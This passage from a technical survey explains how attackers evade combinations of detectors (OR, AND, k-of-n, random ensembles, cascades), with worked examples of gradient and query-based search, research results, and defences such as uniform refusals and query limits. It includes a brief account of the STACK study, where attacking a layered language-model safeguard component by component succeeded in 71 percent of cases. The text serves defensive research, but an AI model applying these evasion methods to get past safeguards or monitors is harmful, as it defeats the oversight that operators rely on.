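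Padding that makes pairs of neighbouring bytes look normal may still leave the wrong frequencies for pairs of bytes farther apart, so the attacker has to match several sets of frequencies at once. But all the classifiers learn from the same normal traffic, so copying long passages of it into the attack would help match the frequencies at every distance, as long as the packet still had room for the malicious code.

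The notes list several ways to combine the classifiers' estimates of how normal a packet is. Flagging a packet when the lowest estimate falls below a threshold is an OR rule, flagging it when the highest does is an AND rule, and averaging the estimates is a score sum.

### Combining image detectors after 2017

Researchers continued to find that image detectors catch partly different attacks. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) combined three detectors that examine an image classifier's hidden layers. For each pair of detectors, there were many altered images that only one of the two caught. A weighted sum of the three detectors' scores had the largest area under the ROC curve in nearly all of 24 settings. In one of the harder settings, the area was 0.83 for the sum and 0.79 for the best single detector.

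These attacks targeted only the classifier. Craighero and colleagues expected that fooling three such different detectors at once would be difficult, but they left adaptive attacks to later work. The 2017 results are a reason to doubt that expectation.

The weighted sum was tested on kinds of attack that hadn't been used to set its weights. In one case, two of the detectors had areas under the ROC curve of 0.98 and 0.96, but the third had only 0.31, worse than guessing, and the sum fell to 0.60. Although the detectors did differ, the sum did much worse than two of them because its weights had been set using a different attack.

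In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) paired a detector with image classifiers trained on manipulated images to make them harder to fool. They tested the combination against an adaptive attacker and compared the result with the independence estimate. Only one of the two parts is a detector, but the OR logic still applies because the attacker must both fool the classifier and avoid the alarm. The estimate comes from the OR formula for independent detectors, with the share of attacks that the classifier resists as one of the detection rates. The next table compares it with the measured result for three classifiers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the detection rate among images that fooled the classifier.

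| Classifier resists | Detector flags, all altered images | Independence estimate | Measured | Detector flags, images that fooled the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 68.3% | 74.6% | 70.9% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 61.7% |

With the two weaker classifiers, the detector did better than average on the images that fooled the classifier, so the system let through fewer attacks than independence predicted. The images that fooled the strongest classifier were harder than average for the detector, and the system let through 16.9 percent of attacks rather than the predicted 11.9 percent. This may be because a robust classifier stops the easy attacks and leaves the hard ones for the detector. With only three classifiers, other differences between them could also explain the result.

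Adding the detector helped in all three cases. Even with the strongest classifier, it raised the share of attacks stopped from 55.9 to 83.1 percent.

### Building and training for diversity

One remedy for shared weaknesses is to train detectors to have different ones. The specialists of 2017 were an early attempt, in which each classifier learned a different subset of the digits. A more direct method trains several models together and penalizes them for being too similar. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) encouraged the models to differ in how they ranked the wrong answers, and reported that attacks transferred less easily between them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then defeated 13 published defences, including this one, with attacks designed for each. Even if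 attacks on one model often fail against another, there may still be a single change that fools both.

Yun and colleagues built a detector whose diversity comes from its design instead of a penalty. It adds the squares of two normalized scores, both fitted only to harmless images. *Recovery Testing* (RT) checks whether the signals in the classifier's middle layers match those predicted from its last hidden layer. *Logit-layer Testing* (LT) checks whether slightly transforming the image changes the classifier's output more than it should.

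Yun and colleagues used two adaptive methods to attack the combined detector and each score on its own. The figures below are the share of attacks that the system stopped, either because the classifier still answered correctly or because the detector raised an alarm. Every version had a false-positive rate of 50 percent.

| Detector | First attack method | Second attack method | Lower of the two |
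| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT alone | 56.2% | 75.6% | 56.2% |
| LT alone | 55.3% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Both combined | 80.8% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

The combination was far better than either score under the first method but worse than RT alone under the second. Because an attacker can choose the method, the last column gives the fairest comparison, and there the combination leads by 12 percentage points.

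This result supports diversity more than the 2017 results did, but it depends on a detector that flags half of all harmless images, which no operator would accept. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the combined detector stopped only 21 to 23 percent of attacks by the second method. When Yun and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with one trained to resist manipulation, the system stopped more than 93 percent at the same false-positive rate. Some of that gain must come from the classifier, because it can stop an attack without any alarm.

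They also measured whether the changes that help an attacker with one task help with another. On images that had already fooled the classifier, the changes that would lower RT and those that would lower LT were usually almost at right angles, so lowering one score had little effect on the other. The changes that would fool the classifier more thoroughly and those that would lower RT were about 140 degrees apart, so they partly opposed each other. In the earlier linear example, two equally distant boundaries at that angle would make evading both about 2.9 times as hard as evading one. Real boundaries curve, and an attacker can look for a way around the conflict, which may be why the detector still let most attacks through at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

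## Searching for an input that passes every detector

The evasion cost is the size of the smallest change that gets past a system, but an attacker still has to find that change. A white-box attacker can compute every detector's score for any input, and so can treat the search as an optimization problem. Let mᵢ(x) be detector i's score minus its threshold, so that the detector raises an alarm when mᵢ(x) ≥ 0.

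Under AND, the attacker solves n separate problems and keeps the cheapest answer:

for each i, minimize cost(x) subject to mᵢ(x) < 0

Under OR, the attacker solves one problem with n constraints:

minimize cost(x) subject to m₁(x) < 0, m₂(x) < 0, …, mₙ(x) < 0

In both cases, x must still work as an attack. Under AND, an attacker who gets stuck on one detector loses little, because evading any of the other n − 1 is enough. Under OR, a step that helps against one detector may undo progress against another.

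Most white-box attacks use *gradient descent*. A detector's gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest, and the attacker takes small steps the opposite way. This method needs a single number to reduce, so an OR attacker has to combine the n constraints into one. The simplest choice is the plain sum m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ. Another is the sum of violations, which counts only detectors that still raise an alarm:

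max(m₁, 0) + max(m₂, 0) + … + max(mₙ, 0)

A third is the largest violation, max(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

### Two detectors with conflicting gradients

In this example, two linear detectors are at an angle of 120 degrees, and the attack starts at distance 1 from each boundary. By the earlier formula, evading both requires a change of length 2, and we allow the attacker up to 2.2. Detector 1's score falls by 3 for each unit the attacker moves straight towards its boundary, and detector 2's score falls by 1, so the attack starts 3 above the first threshold and 1 above the second.

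| Change | m₁ | m₂ | Plain sum | Sum of violations | Largest violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.2 in the direction that lowers the plain sum fastest | −3.24 | 1.42 | −1.82 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2.2 in the direction halfway between the detectors | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | none |

An attacker who minimizes the plain sum ends up with the input in the second row, where detector 2 raises an alarm by a wider margin than at the start. The input in the third row evades both detectors, but its plain sum is higher, so this search rejects it. Detector 1's steeper score dominates the sum, and the search keeps lowering that score long after detector 1 has stopped raising an alarm.

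Minimizing the sum of violations avoids this. The search starts in the same direction, but once detector 1 passes the input, only detector 2's gradient counts. A step that lowers detector 2's score may trigger detector 1 again, and the next step corrects for that. With small steps, the search follows detector 1's boundary to the corner where the two boundaries meet, at distance 2. Minimizing the largest violation leads to the same corner. It lowers detector 1's score until both scores are about 1.3 above their thresholds, then alternates between the two detectors. With either method, the attacker should aim slightly below each threshold.

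The two penalties differ more when no change within the limit evades every detector. Minimizing the largest violation spreads the remaining excess across the detectors and may leave all of them raising an alarm, while minimizing the sum of violations may get the input past some of them. Neither result evades an OR rule, but the second may evade a k-of-n rule.

Attackers can also remove the part of each step that would raise another detector's score. In the example, once detector 1 passes the input, the attacker lowers detector 2's score with steps at right angles to detector 1's gradient, which leaves detector 1's score unchanged. Bryniarski and colleagues (2021) use this method in their orthogonal-gradient attacks.

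With linear detectors, both penalties are convex, so the search can't get trapped in a local minimum that isn't global. This isn't guaranteed with neural networks. Their gradients vary with the input, and where two of them are equal and opposite, the plain sum has zero slope and the search stops, even if another path leads to an input that passes every detector.

A stalled search can make a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers usually measure robustness by running an attack and counting the inputs on which it fails. The attack may fail on an input because no evasion exists or because it searched badly, so the count is only an upper limit on robustness. In the example, a tester who used the plain sum would wrongly conclude that the system stops the attack.

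Testing with an adaptive attack doesn't rule out this mistake. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the designers of most of the 13 defences Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020 had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

### Attacks as a game

Perdomo and Singer treat an attack on several classifiers as a zero-sum game. The defender picks one classifier from a known set, and the attacker picks a change to the input, within a size limit. The attacker wins if the chosen classifier misclassifies the altered input. Both sides may randomize their choices, and the attacker tries to maximize the success rate it can guarantee whichever classifier the defender picks.

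Their algorithm starts by giving every classifier the same weight. In each round, it finds the change to the input that fools the largest total weight of classifiers, then reduces the weights of those classifiers so the next round concentrates on the others. The attacker then picks at random from the changes found in all the rounds. The number of rounds needed to get within δ of the best possible success rate grows with ln(n)/δ², where n is the number of classifiers, so doubling n adds relatively few rounds.

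Finding the best change in each round is the hard part. With linear classifiers, the algorithm can do this exactly by looking for the shortest move into each region of the input space. Five yes-or-no detectors create at most 32 regions, which are easy to search, but 40 could create about a trillion. Perdomo and Singer proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the number of input features. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

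Adding detectors doesn't necessarily make OR hard to attack. If some change within the limit fools all the linear classifiers, gradient descent on the sum of violations gets as close to such a change as the attacker likes, and the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of classifiers. AND is also easy to attack, since the attacker only has to check each detector separately.

The search is hard under rules between AND and OR, where the attacker has to choose which detectors to defeat. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any change within a limit fools at least a given share of a set of linear classifiers, which is the question an attacker faces under a k-of-n rule. Against a 20-of-40 rule, the attacker has to get past 21 detectors, which can be chosen in about 131 billion ways.

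Even there, NP-hardness is weak protection. It concerns the worst possible sets of detectors, and the search may be easy for an operator's own set. The attacker also doesn't need the best answer, or an answer for every message. A spammer can drop an advertisement that proves difficult and try another. Attackers routinely fool neural networks, even though finding the smallest change that fools a single network is intractable.

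Perdomo and Singer's experiments show how much the search method matters. They used five linear classifiers for handwritten digits, each trained with a random three-quarters of the pixels blanked out, and five standard neural networks for photographs. They attacked 100 images of each kind. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often a single change fooled all five classifiers. If a correct answer from any classifier counts as an alarm, this is the evasion rate under OR.

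| Attack aimed at | Digits, linear classifiers | Photographs, neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the best single classifier to target | 0% | 1% |
| the average of the five | 45% | 45% |
| all five jointly | 70% | 64% |

A tester who used only the first attack would have concluded that five classifiers together are almost impossible to fool. The joint search is exact for the linear classifiers, so the other 30 percent of digits resisted every change within the limit. For the neural networks, the remaining 36 percent may include some digits for which the search missed a change that works.

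### Choosing a detector at random

A defender can also keep several detectors and secretly pick one at random for each input, which takes no more computation than running a single detector. An input that fools every detector always passes, and one that fools only some of them passes whenever the system picks one of those. Random choice is therefore never harder to evade than OR with the same thresholds. Attackers can also improve their odds by resending an input. If it fools one of two equally likely detectors, at least one of ten copies gets through with a probability of 99.9 percent, unless someone responds to the alarms.

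Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when random choice pays with two classifiers. Let p be the probability of using the first, and Δ the share of inputs on which they disagree. A targeted attacker crafts an input that fools one classifier, and in their model it also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker's success rate is then

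1 − (1 − p)Δ when aiming at the first, and 1 − pΔ when aiming at the second.

The attacker chooses the higher of the two, so the defender does best with p = 1/2, even if one classifier is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 10 percent of inputs, randomizing lowers the success rate from 100 to 95 percent. Running both under OR would lower it to 90 percent but produce more false positives.

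Accurate classifiers gain even less. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2 percent of inputs can disagree on at most 4 percent, so the attack still succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign of the tension between accuracy today and resistance to later attacks, not as a reason to use worse classifiers.

They found that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs instead of one carefully chosen input. They also noted that an attacker who knows both classifiers can look for an input that fools both, and that no choice of p helps against this. They were unsure how hard such an input would be to find, a question that later joint attacks address.

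### How weak searches flattered random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues reported that choosing at random between two neural networks was much more robust than using a single network. They trained the first network to resist manipulated images and the second on images made to fool the first. They tested each pair by following the gradient of the two networks' average loss, a measure of how wrong the networks are.

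In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed why this search fails. For linear classifiers, each step on the average loss is the same as a step against a single imaginary classifier, which may not resemble either real one. Suppose the limit in the earlier example is 1.2 instead of 2.2. The attacker can fool either detector alone with a change of 1, but moving 1.2 in the direction halfway between them covers only 0.6 of the distance to each boundary and fools neither. An AND system tested with this search would therefore wrongly look safe.

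The paper's own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time and keeps a step only if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one pair of networks had an accuracy of 61.1 percent under the earlier attack and 40.7 percent under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7 percent, so adding the second made the system weaker. Running the earlier attack from ten random starting points made the pair look slightly more robust, at 63.0 percent, because the change to an image with the highest average loss isn't necessarily the one that fools the most networks.

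ARC has the opposite weakness. It deals with one network at a time, so it can miss a change that fools several. The lattice climber attack of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues keeps a pool of networks that the current change fools. It tries to add one network at a time, using the sum of violations over the whole pool, and skips any network it can't fool together with the networks already in the pool. With linear classifiers and suitable settings, it always ends with a pool to which no other classifier can be added, so it finds a change that fools every classifier if one exists.

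They tested the three attacks on networks from several published training methods. The table shows the accuracy of random ensembles of three networks when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest figure in each row is the best available estimate of robustness.

| Training method | Average loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
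| ADP, which diversifies the wrong answers | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL, which pushes the gradients apart | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, which diversifies the weaknesses | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Training on manipulated images | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |

Under the average-loss attack, DVERGE appears almost as robust as training on manipulated images, but the lattice climber removes nearly all of that robustness, leaving an average accuracy of 1.9 percent. If the system uses the three DVERGE networks equally often, then at most 5.7 percent of images were classified correctly by at least one of them. An OR-style system that needed only one network to classify an image correctly would therefore have failed on at least 94 percent.

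The average-loss attack did better than the lattice climber against ADP, the diversity method of Pang, Xu and colleagues. It also did better against ensembles of eight GAL networks, reducing their accuracy to 3.9 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for the lattice climber. A tester should therefore run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues allowed the average-loss attack up to ten times as many steps as their lattice climber, plus five restarts, so too little computation doesn't explain its failures elsewhere. They concluded that the robustness of a random ensemble depends largely on its individual networks and often only matches that of a single network.

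### What a robust detector would imply

Some researchers leave a vulnerable classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects manipulated inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that building a robust detector is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier.

A system that labels or rejects each input is robust on an input x at distance e if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within distance e. The system may contain any number of detectors under an OR rule, since the proof doesn't depend on its internal design.

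Tramèr turns such a system into a classifier that never needs to reject an altered input z within distance e/2 of x:

1. If the system gives z a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search everything within e/2 of z for an input that the system accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always finds an input, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the system accepts x. Any input it finds is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, so the input is at most e from x. The system accepted the input, so by assumption its label is correct. A detector robust at distance e therefore implies a classifier robust at e/2, although the search in step 2 may be too slow to be practical.

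Conversely, a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at e by rejecting any input within e/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may also reject some unaltered inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. Tramèr compares the two results to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

For filters that only pass inputs or raise alarms, the construction turns a filter that resists evasion into a slow one that resists both evasion and forced false alarms, at half the distance. Suppose the first filter passes unaltered harmless inputs and raises an alarm on any malicious input altered by up to e, but an attacker can easily force false alarms. The second filter raises an alarm exactly when the first would do so on every input within e/2. A malicious input altered by up to e/2 still raises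 an alarm, because every input the second filter checks is within e of the original. A harmless input altered by up to e/2 still passes, because the unaltered original is among the inputs checked and the first filter passes it.

The classifiers that Tramèr's construction produces are slow, but he argues that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. It can therefore be used to check claims about detectors. For example, a claim of 90 percent robust accuracy with a detector on CIFAR-10, for pixel changes of up to 8/255, implies that a classifier can reach 90 percent at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79 percent. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of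 those papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely.

An added detector can still help, and the result does not rule out that it could double the distance at which a system is robust. But if a classifier is otherwise easy to fool, claiming that a detector, or an OR of several, has solved the problem requires as much evidence as claiming to have built a robust classifier.

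### Malware, network traffic and spam

Attacks on security data face obstacles that image attacks don't. Decision trees, which are common in malware detection, have no useful gradients. Many features can take only certain values, and an altered program still has to run.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, built a platform for testing ensembles under these conditions. They used five data sets, one each of network intrusions, encrypted malware traffic and Twitter spam, and two of malware. They ran 15 attacks on 12 detectors and tested eight defences. Three of the defences were ensembles of neural networks, decision trees or both, and the other five trained detectors on manipulated examples.

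Six of the attacks used gradients, and six others estimated a direction from the detector's outputs or searched without one. The last three combined several attacks. In the adaptive version, the attacker mixed the changes from the separate attacks and tuned the weight of each to the detector under attack. Zhang and colleagues restricted the changes to keep them realistic. For malware, the attacker could only add bytes to the end of a file or fill unused gaps in it. For network traffic, the attacker could change some features freely but had to recalculate those that depended on them and leave the rest unchanged.

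Researchers found that ensembles weren't reliably more robust than single detectors, and that adaptive attacks easily defeated simple ensemble defences. This agrees with the 2017 result on combining weak image defences. They reported that their own training method, which adjusts the mix of manipulated examples, withstood several attacks at once, including an adaptive one. That claim rests on attacks they chose and tuned themselves, and they made most of the changes to lists of features rather than to working programs or live traffic.

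## What an attacker can learn from queries

An attacker who can't see the detectors' scores or gradients may still be able to submit inputs, called *queries*, and see which ones raise an alarm. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a version of an attack that passes and is nearly as useful to the attacker as the best version that passes.

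In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker knows which features the detector uses and the penalty for changing each one. The attacker also has an ideal attack, one input that raises an alarm, and one that passes, which for a spammer could be any ordinary legitimate message. Lowd and Meek consider an attack efficient if the number of queries is at most polynomial, roughly meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. With n = 40 features, an attack that needs n² queries takes 1,600, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about a trillion.

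### One linear detector

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 12, but the attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold. The attacker's ideal attack is (5, 4), which scores 19 and so raises the alarm, and the attacker knows that (0, 0) passes. Lowd and Meek's method works as follows.

1. Change the features one at a time from the alarming input's values to the passing input's values until the alarm stops. Here (0, 4) passes, so x₁ must affect the score.
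2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input is almost exactly at the threshold, at about (2.67, 4).
3. Lower x₁ by 1, then raise x₂ until the alarm returns. This takes 3 units, so one unit of x₁ counts as much as three of x₂. Repeat for any other features.
4. Return to the ideal attack and change only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

If changing x₁ costs 2 per unit and changing x₂ costs 1, the attacker should lower x₁, because removing the 7 excess points that way costs about 4.67, compared with 7 for lowering x₂. With a polynomial number of queries, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

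Many real features, such as a word in a message, are either present or absent. A spammer can remove a given word only once, so even the easiest evasion may need many changes. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even deciding whether a particular feature can affect the result is NP-hard.

The attacker doesn't need that knowledge. They start from a message that passes and list the changes that separate it from their ideal message. They then undo any change that isn't needed to pass, and replace any two changes with a single new one where that works. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary, provided that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would lower the score more than the two least useful current changes together, so the attacker could still make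 a replacement.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a related statistical method. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. The simulated spammer could change only words from a chosen list, except when searching for a first feature that affected the filter's decision. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

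| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the successful runs came within 17 percent of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50 percent. The table omits the 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6 percent against maximum entropy that never found a feature that changed the result. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages. They designed the method to be easy to analyse, so the query counts are higher than a practical attack would need.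 Both filters flagged 10 percent of legitimate mail, and stricter limits on false positives would have made them easier to evade.

### How AND and OR shape the search

A flat boundary divides the input space into two *half-spaces*. With linear detectors, the passing region under OR and the alarm region under AND are both intersections of half-spaces. Such an intersection is always *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Under a k-of-n rule with 1 < k < n, usually neither region is convex.

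In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues deliberately combined linear classifiers with OR by taking the highest of their scores, so harmless inputs lie inside a convex region and malicious ones outside it. Each linear classifier can specialize in one kind of malicious input, which helps when different kinds have conflicting patterns.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that attackers can exploit a detector when either the inputs it passes or the inputs it flags form a convex region. If costs add up across features, an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum evasion cost with polynomially many queries. The two cases require different search methods.

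In an example with two features, the ideal attack is at (0, 0), and each unit of change to either feature adds 1 to the cost. Detector 1 raises an alarm when x₁ ≤ 3, and detector 2 when x₂ ≤ 5. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around (0, 0), with corners at (±C, 0) and (0, ±C).

Under AND, the attacker only has to test the four corners of the diamond at each cost. At a cost of 2, all four raise an alarm. The alarm region is convex, so every other point in the diamond raises an alarm too, and the minimum evasion cost is more than 2. At a cost of 4, the corner (4, 0) passes, so the minimum is at most 4. The attacker keeps testing costs between these two limits and closes in on the true minimum of 3.

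With D features, the diamond has 2D corners. Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 100. Getting within 10 percent of that minimum takes six rounds of up to 200 queries each, or at most 1,200 queries. A refined version follows one direction for several rounds before checking the others, which lowers the worst-case number of queries when the attacker wants high precision. Against a single linear detector, it needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

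Each corner differs from the ideal attack in only one feature. So under AND with linear detectors and additive costs, an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost by changing a single feature, if that feature can take any value.

Testing corners fails under OR. An input now passes only if x₁ > 3 and x₂ > 5, so the minimum cost is 8. At a cost of 10, all four corners of the diamond still raise an alarm, although (4, 6) costs 10 and passes. The attacker has to find out whether the passing region overlaps the diamond anywhere, including away from the corners.

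For this case, Nelson and colleagues proposed a randomized search. Convexity helps because every input on the straight line from a known passing input to the lowest-cost one also passes, and the cost falls along the way. An attacker at (9, 9) can therefore get close to (3, 5) without crossing the alarm region. But the attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance, and changing one feature at a time can leave them stuck on a slanted boundary.

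The randomized search works for any convex cost, including straight-line distance. The corner test fails for straight-line distance because the inputs within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners. Nelson and colleagues say that when the alarm region is convex, finding an evasion of near-minimal cost is hard for general convex costs. However, they are considering all convex alarm regions, not only the simple ones that a few linear detectors produce.

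Neither search reconstructs the boundary between alarms and passes. For general convex regions, the number of queries needed to do so grows exponentially with the number of features. In a longer paper, Nelson and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only one good input, so most of the boundary can remain unknown. They also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and that the detectors don't change during the search. Either assumption can fail, since a spammer may not be able to write a message with the exact features they want to test, and an operator may retrain the filter.

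In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke proved a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to match the best white-box attack. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is. They used it to prove security guarantees for two standard learning methods on two artificial tasks.

### Yes-or-no features and separate features

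Features that are either present or absent can make the search far harder. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that passes just two inputs, one of which the attacker prefers. An attacker who knows the other one can find the preferred input only by luck or by trying an exponential number of inputs, because each failed query rules out a single candidate.

Two linear detectors are enough to create this situation. Call the two passing inputs P and Q. For an AND system, let detector 1 count the features in which an input differs from P and raise an alarm if the count is above zero, and let detector 2 do the same for Q. Every input except P and Q then sets off both detectors.

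Suppose an OR system has two detectors that both add up the weights of the features present in an input, and the three possible features have weights of 1, 2 and −3. Detector 1 raises an alarm if the total is 1 or more, and detector 2 if it is −1 or less. Only the input with no features and the input with all three total 0, so only those two pass. Similar weights exist for any pair of inputs and any number of features.

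Suppose there are 40 features, and the attacker knows a version that passes with all 40 changed, but another passes with only 10 changed. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 features from 40, and in the worst case the attacker has to try nearly all of them to find the second version. Against one linear detector, Lowd and Meek's method would find a version with at most twice the minimum number of changes in polynomially many queries.

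No operator would use these detectors, because they would block almost every harmless message. The example rules out an efficient method that works against every pair of linear detectors, but it doesn't show that ordinary pairs are hard to search. Stevens and Lowd (2013) studied unions and intersections of half-spaces in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*. In *Research*, an overview of his own work, Lowd says the results show that non-linear classifiers can also be vulnerable to attacks like those on linear ones.

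The search becomes much easier if the detectors use separate features and the attacker knows which features each one uses. Suppose one detector examines a message's text, another examines its attachment, and the system combines them with an OR rule. The attacker starts with a harmless message that passes both detectors. They test each draft of their own text with the harmless attachment, so any alarm must come from the text detector. Once a text passes, they test versions of their own file with the harmless text in the same way. Finally, they combine the text and file that passed.

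When detectors combined with OR use separate features, the attacker must make more changes, because the changes needed to evade each detector add up. But separate features also make those changes easier to find. The attacker can solve one small problem at a time, so the queries for each detector only add up too. If the changes to each part are at most twice the minimum for that part, the changes to the combined message are at most twice the overall minimum.

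Under AND, the attacker can test one detector by keeping the other part of the message in a form that always raises an alarm. But a single passing example may pass only one of the detectors, in which case the attacker also needs an input that passes another detector to find out whether that one is easier to evade.

### When the system names the detector

Suppose an attacker tries random variants of an input against an OR system, and each variant passes each of two detectors with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently. The chance of passing both is

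1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

so an attacker who sees only "blocked" needs about a million tries on average.

Now suppose the system names the first detector that fired, and the attacker can change what one detector examines without affecting the other. The attacker varies the part that detector 1 examines until the system stops naming detector 1, which takes about 1,000 tries. They then keep that part fixed and vary the part that detector 2 examines until it stops firing too. This takes about 1,000 more tries, for a total of about 2,000 instead of a million.

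| Detectors under OR | Average tries, only "blocked" shown | Average tries, first detector named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 million billion | 5,000 |

If the system names every detector that fired, the attacker can vary both parts at once and keep each one as soon as it works. With two detectors, this takes about 1,500 tries on average.

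The savings shrink if the changes interfere with each other. A new variant of the second part may set off detector 1 again, forcing the attacker to redo the first part. In the extreme case, every change affects both detectors unpredictably, and knowing which detector fired doesn't help the attacker.

Under AND, an attacker can evade the same two detectors in about 500 tries without feedback, because evading either one is enough. Feedback can still help an attacker who wants to force a false alarm, because knowing which detector has already fired lets them focus on triggering the other.

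In the STACK study of language-model safeguards (2025), a layered safeguard stopped every attempt of a standard attack, but an attack that targeted its components one at a time got past it in 71 percent of cases.

### Giving attackers less to work with

An OR system should therefore give the same refusal whichever detector fired, with no scores or reason codes. A score is particularly useful to an attacker because it shows whether a change helped even when the input is still blocked. But people whose harmless inputs are blocked then don't learn what to fix. An operator can offer them explanations another way, such as through an appeal to a person, as long as attackers can't use it thousands of times.

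Even if all refusals carry the same message, their response times can give an attacker information. If the system stops at the first alarm, a quick refusal suggests that the first detector fired, and a slower one suggests that the input got past it. Adding a random delay helps only a little, because an attacker can repeat the query and average the times. If the delay has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the average over 400 queries has a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, small enough to reveal a 20-millisecond difference. Sending every refusal after the same fixed time is safer, but it makes all refusals as slow as the slowest detector.

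Uniform refusals protect less when detectors examine separate features. In the text-and-attachment example, the attacker used a harmless attachment to test the text detector alone, and so didn't need to be told which detector caused a refusal. The system would also have to limit the number of queries.

Limiting tries per account and hiding which detector fired work better together. If an operator allows 100 tries per account, an attacker who sees only "blocked" and needs a million tries must use about 10,000 accounts, while one who learns which detector fired needs only about 2,000 tries, or 20 accounts. Either way, the limit is of little use if new accounts are free, so the operator has to make accounts costly or recognize when several belong to the same person.

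The limit should also count blocked queries separately. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that the total number of queries is a flawed measure of an attack's efficiency, because a query that the system flags is worse for the attacker than one that passes. An attacker can often get fewer queries blocked by making more queries in total. Suppose they are looking for a threshold among 1,000 possible positions. Repeated halving takes 10 queries, but the system may block all 10. Starting from the passing side and moving one position at a time causes only one blocked query, but may take 1,000 in total. If the attacker can tolerate two blocked queries, 45 in total are enough. A strict limit on blocked queries therefore slows the search, but the operator still needs a limit on the total.

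Operators can also look for signs of an attacker's search. Nelson and colleagues note that queries close to the ideal attack make the attacker's intentions easier to infer, and that real attackers would often need to stay hidden. Thousands of slightly different versions of the same advertisement from one sender would be an obvious sign. An attacker could spread the versions across many accounts or mix them with ordinary messages, though both take more effort.

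None of these limits affects a spammer who tunes a message against a private copy of SpamAssassin, because only the finished message reaches the victim's server.

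## Cascades: running detectors one after another

Many systems run their detectors in sequence so that some inputs never reach the later ones, which use more resources. In a *confirming cascade*, a later detector examines only what an earlier one flagged, and the system raises an alarm only if both flag the input. This is an AND rule, so an attacker who evades the first detector evades the whole system. In a *filtering chain*, each detector either blocks an input or passes it to the next. This is an OR rule, so an attacker has to evade every detector.

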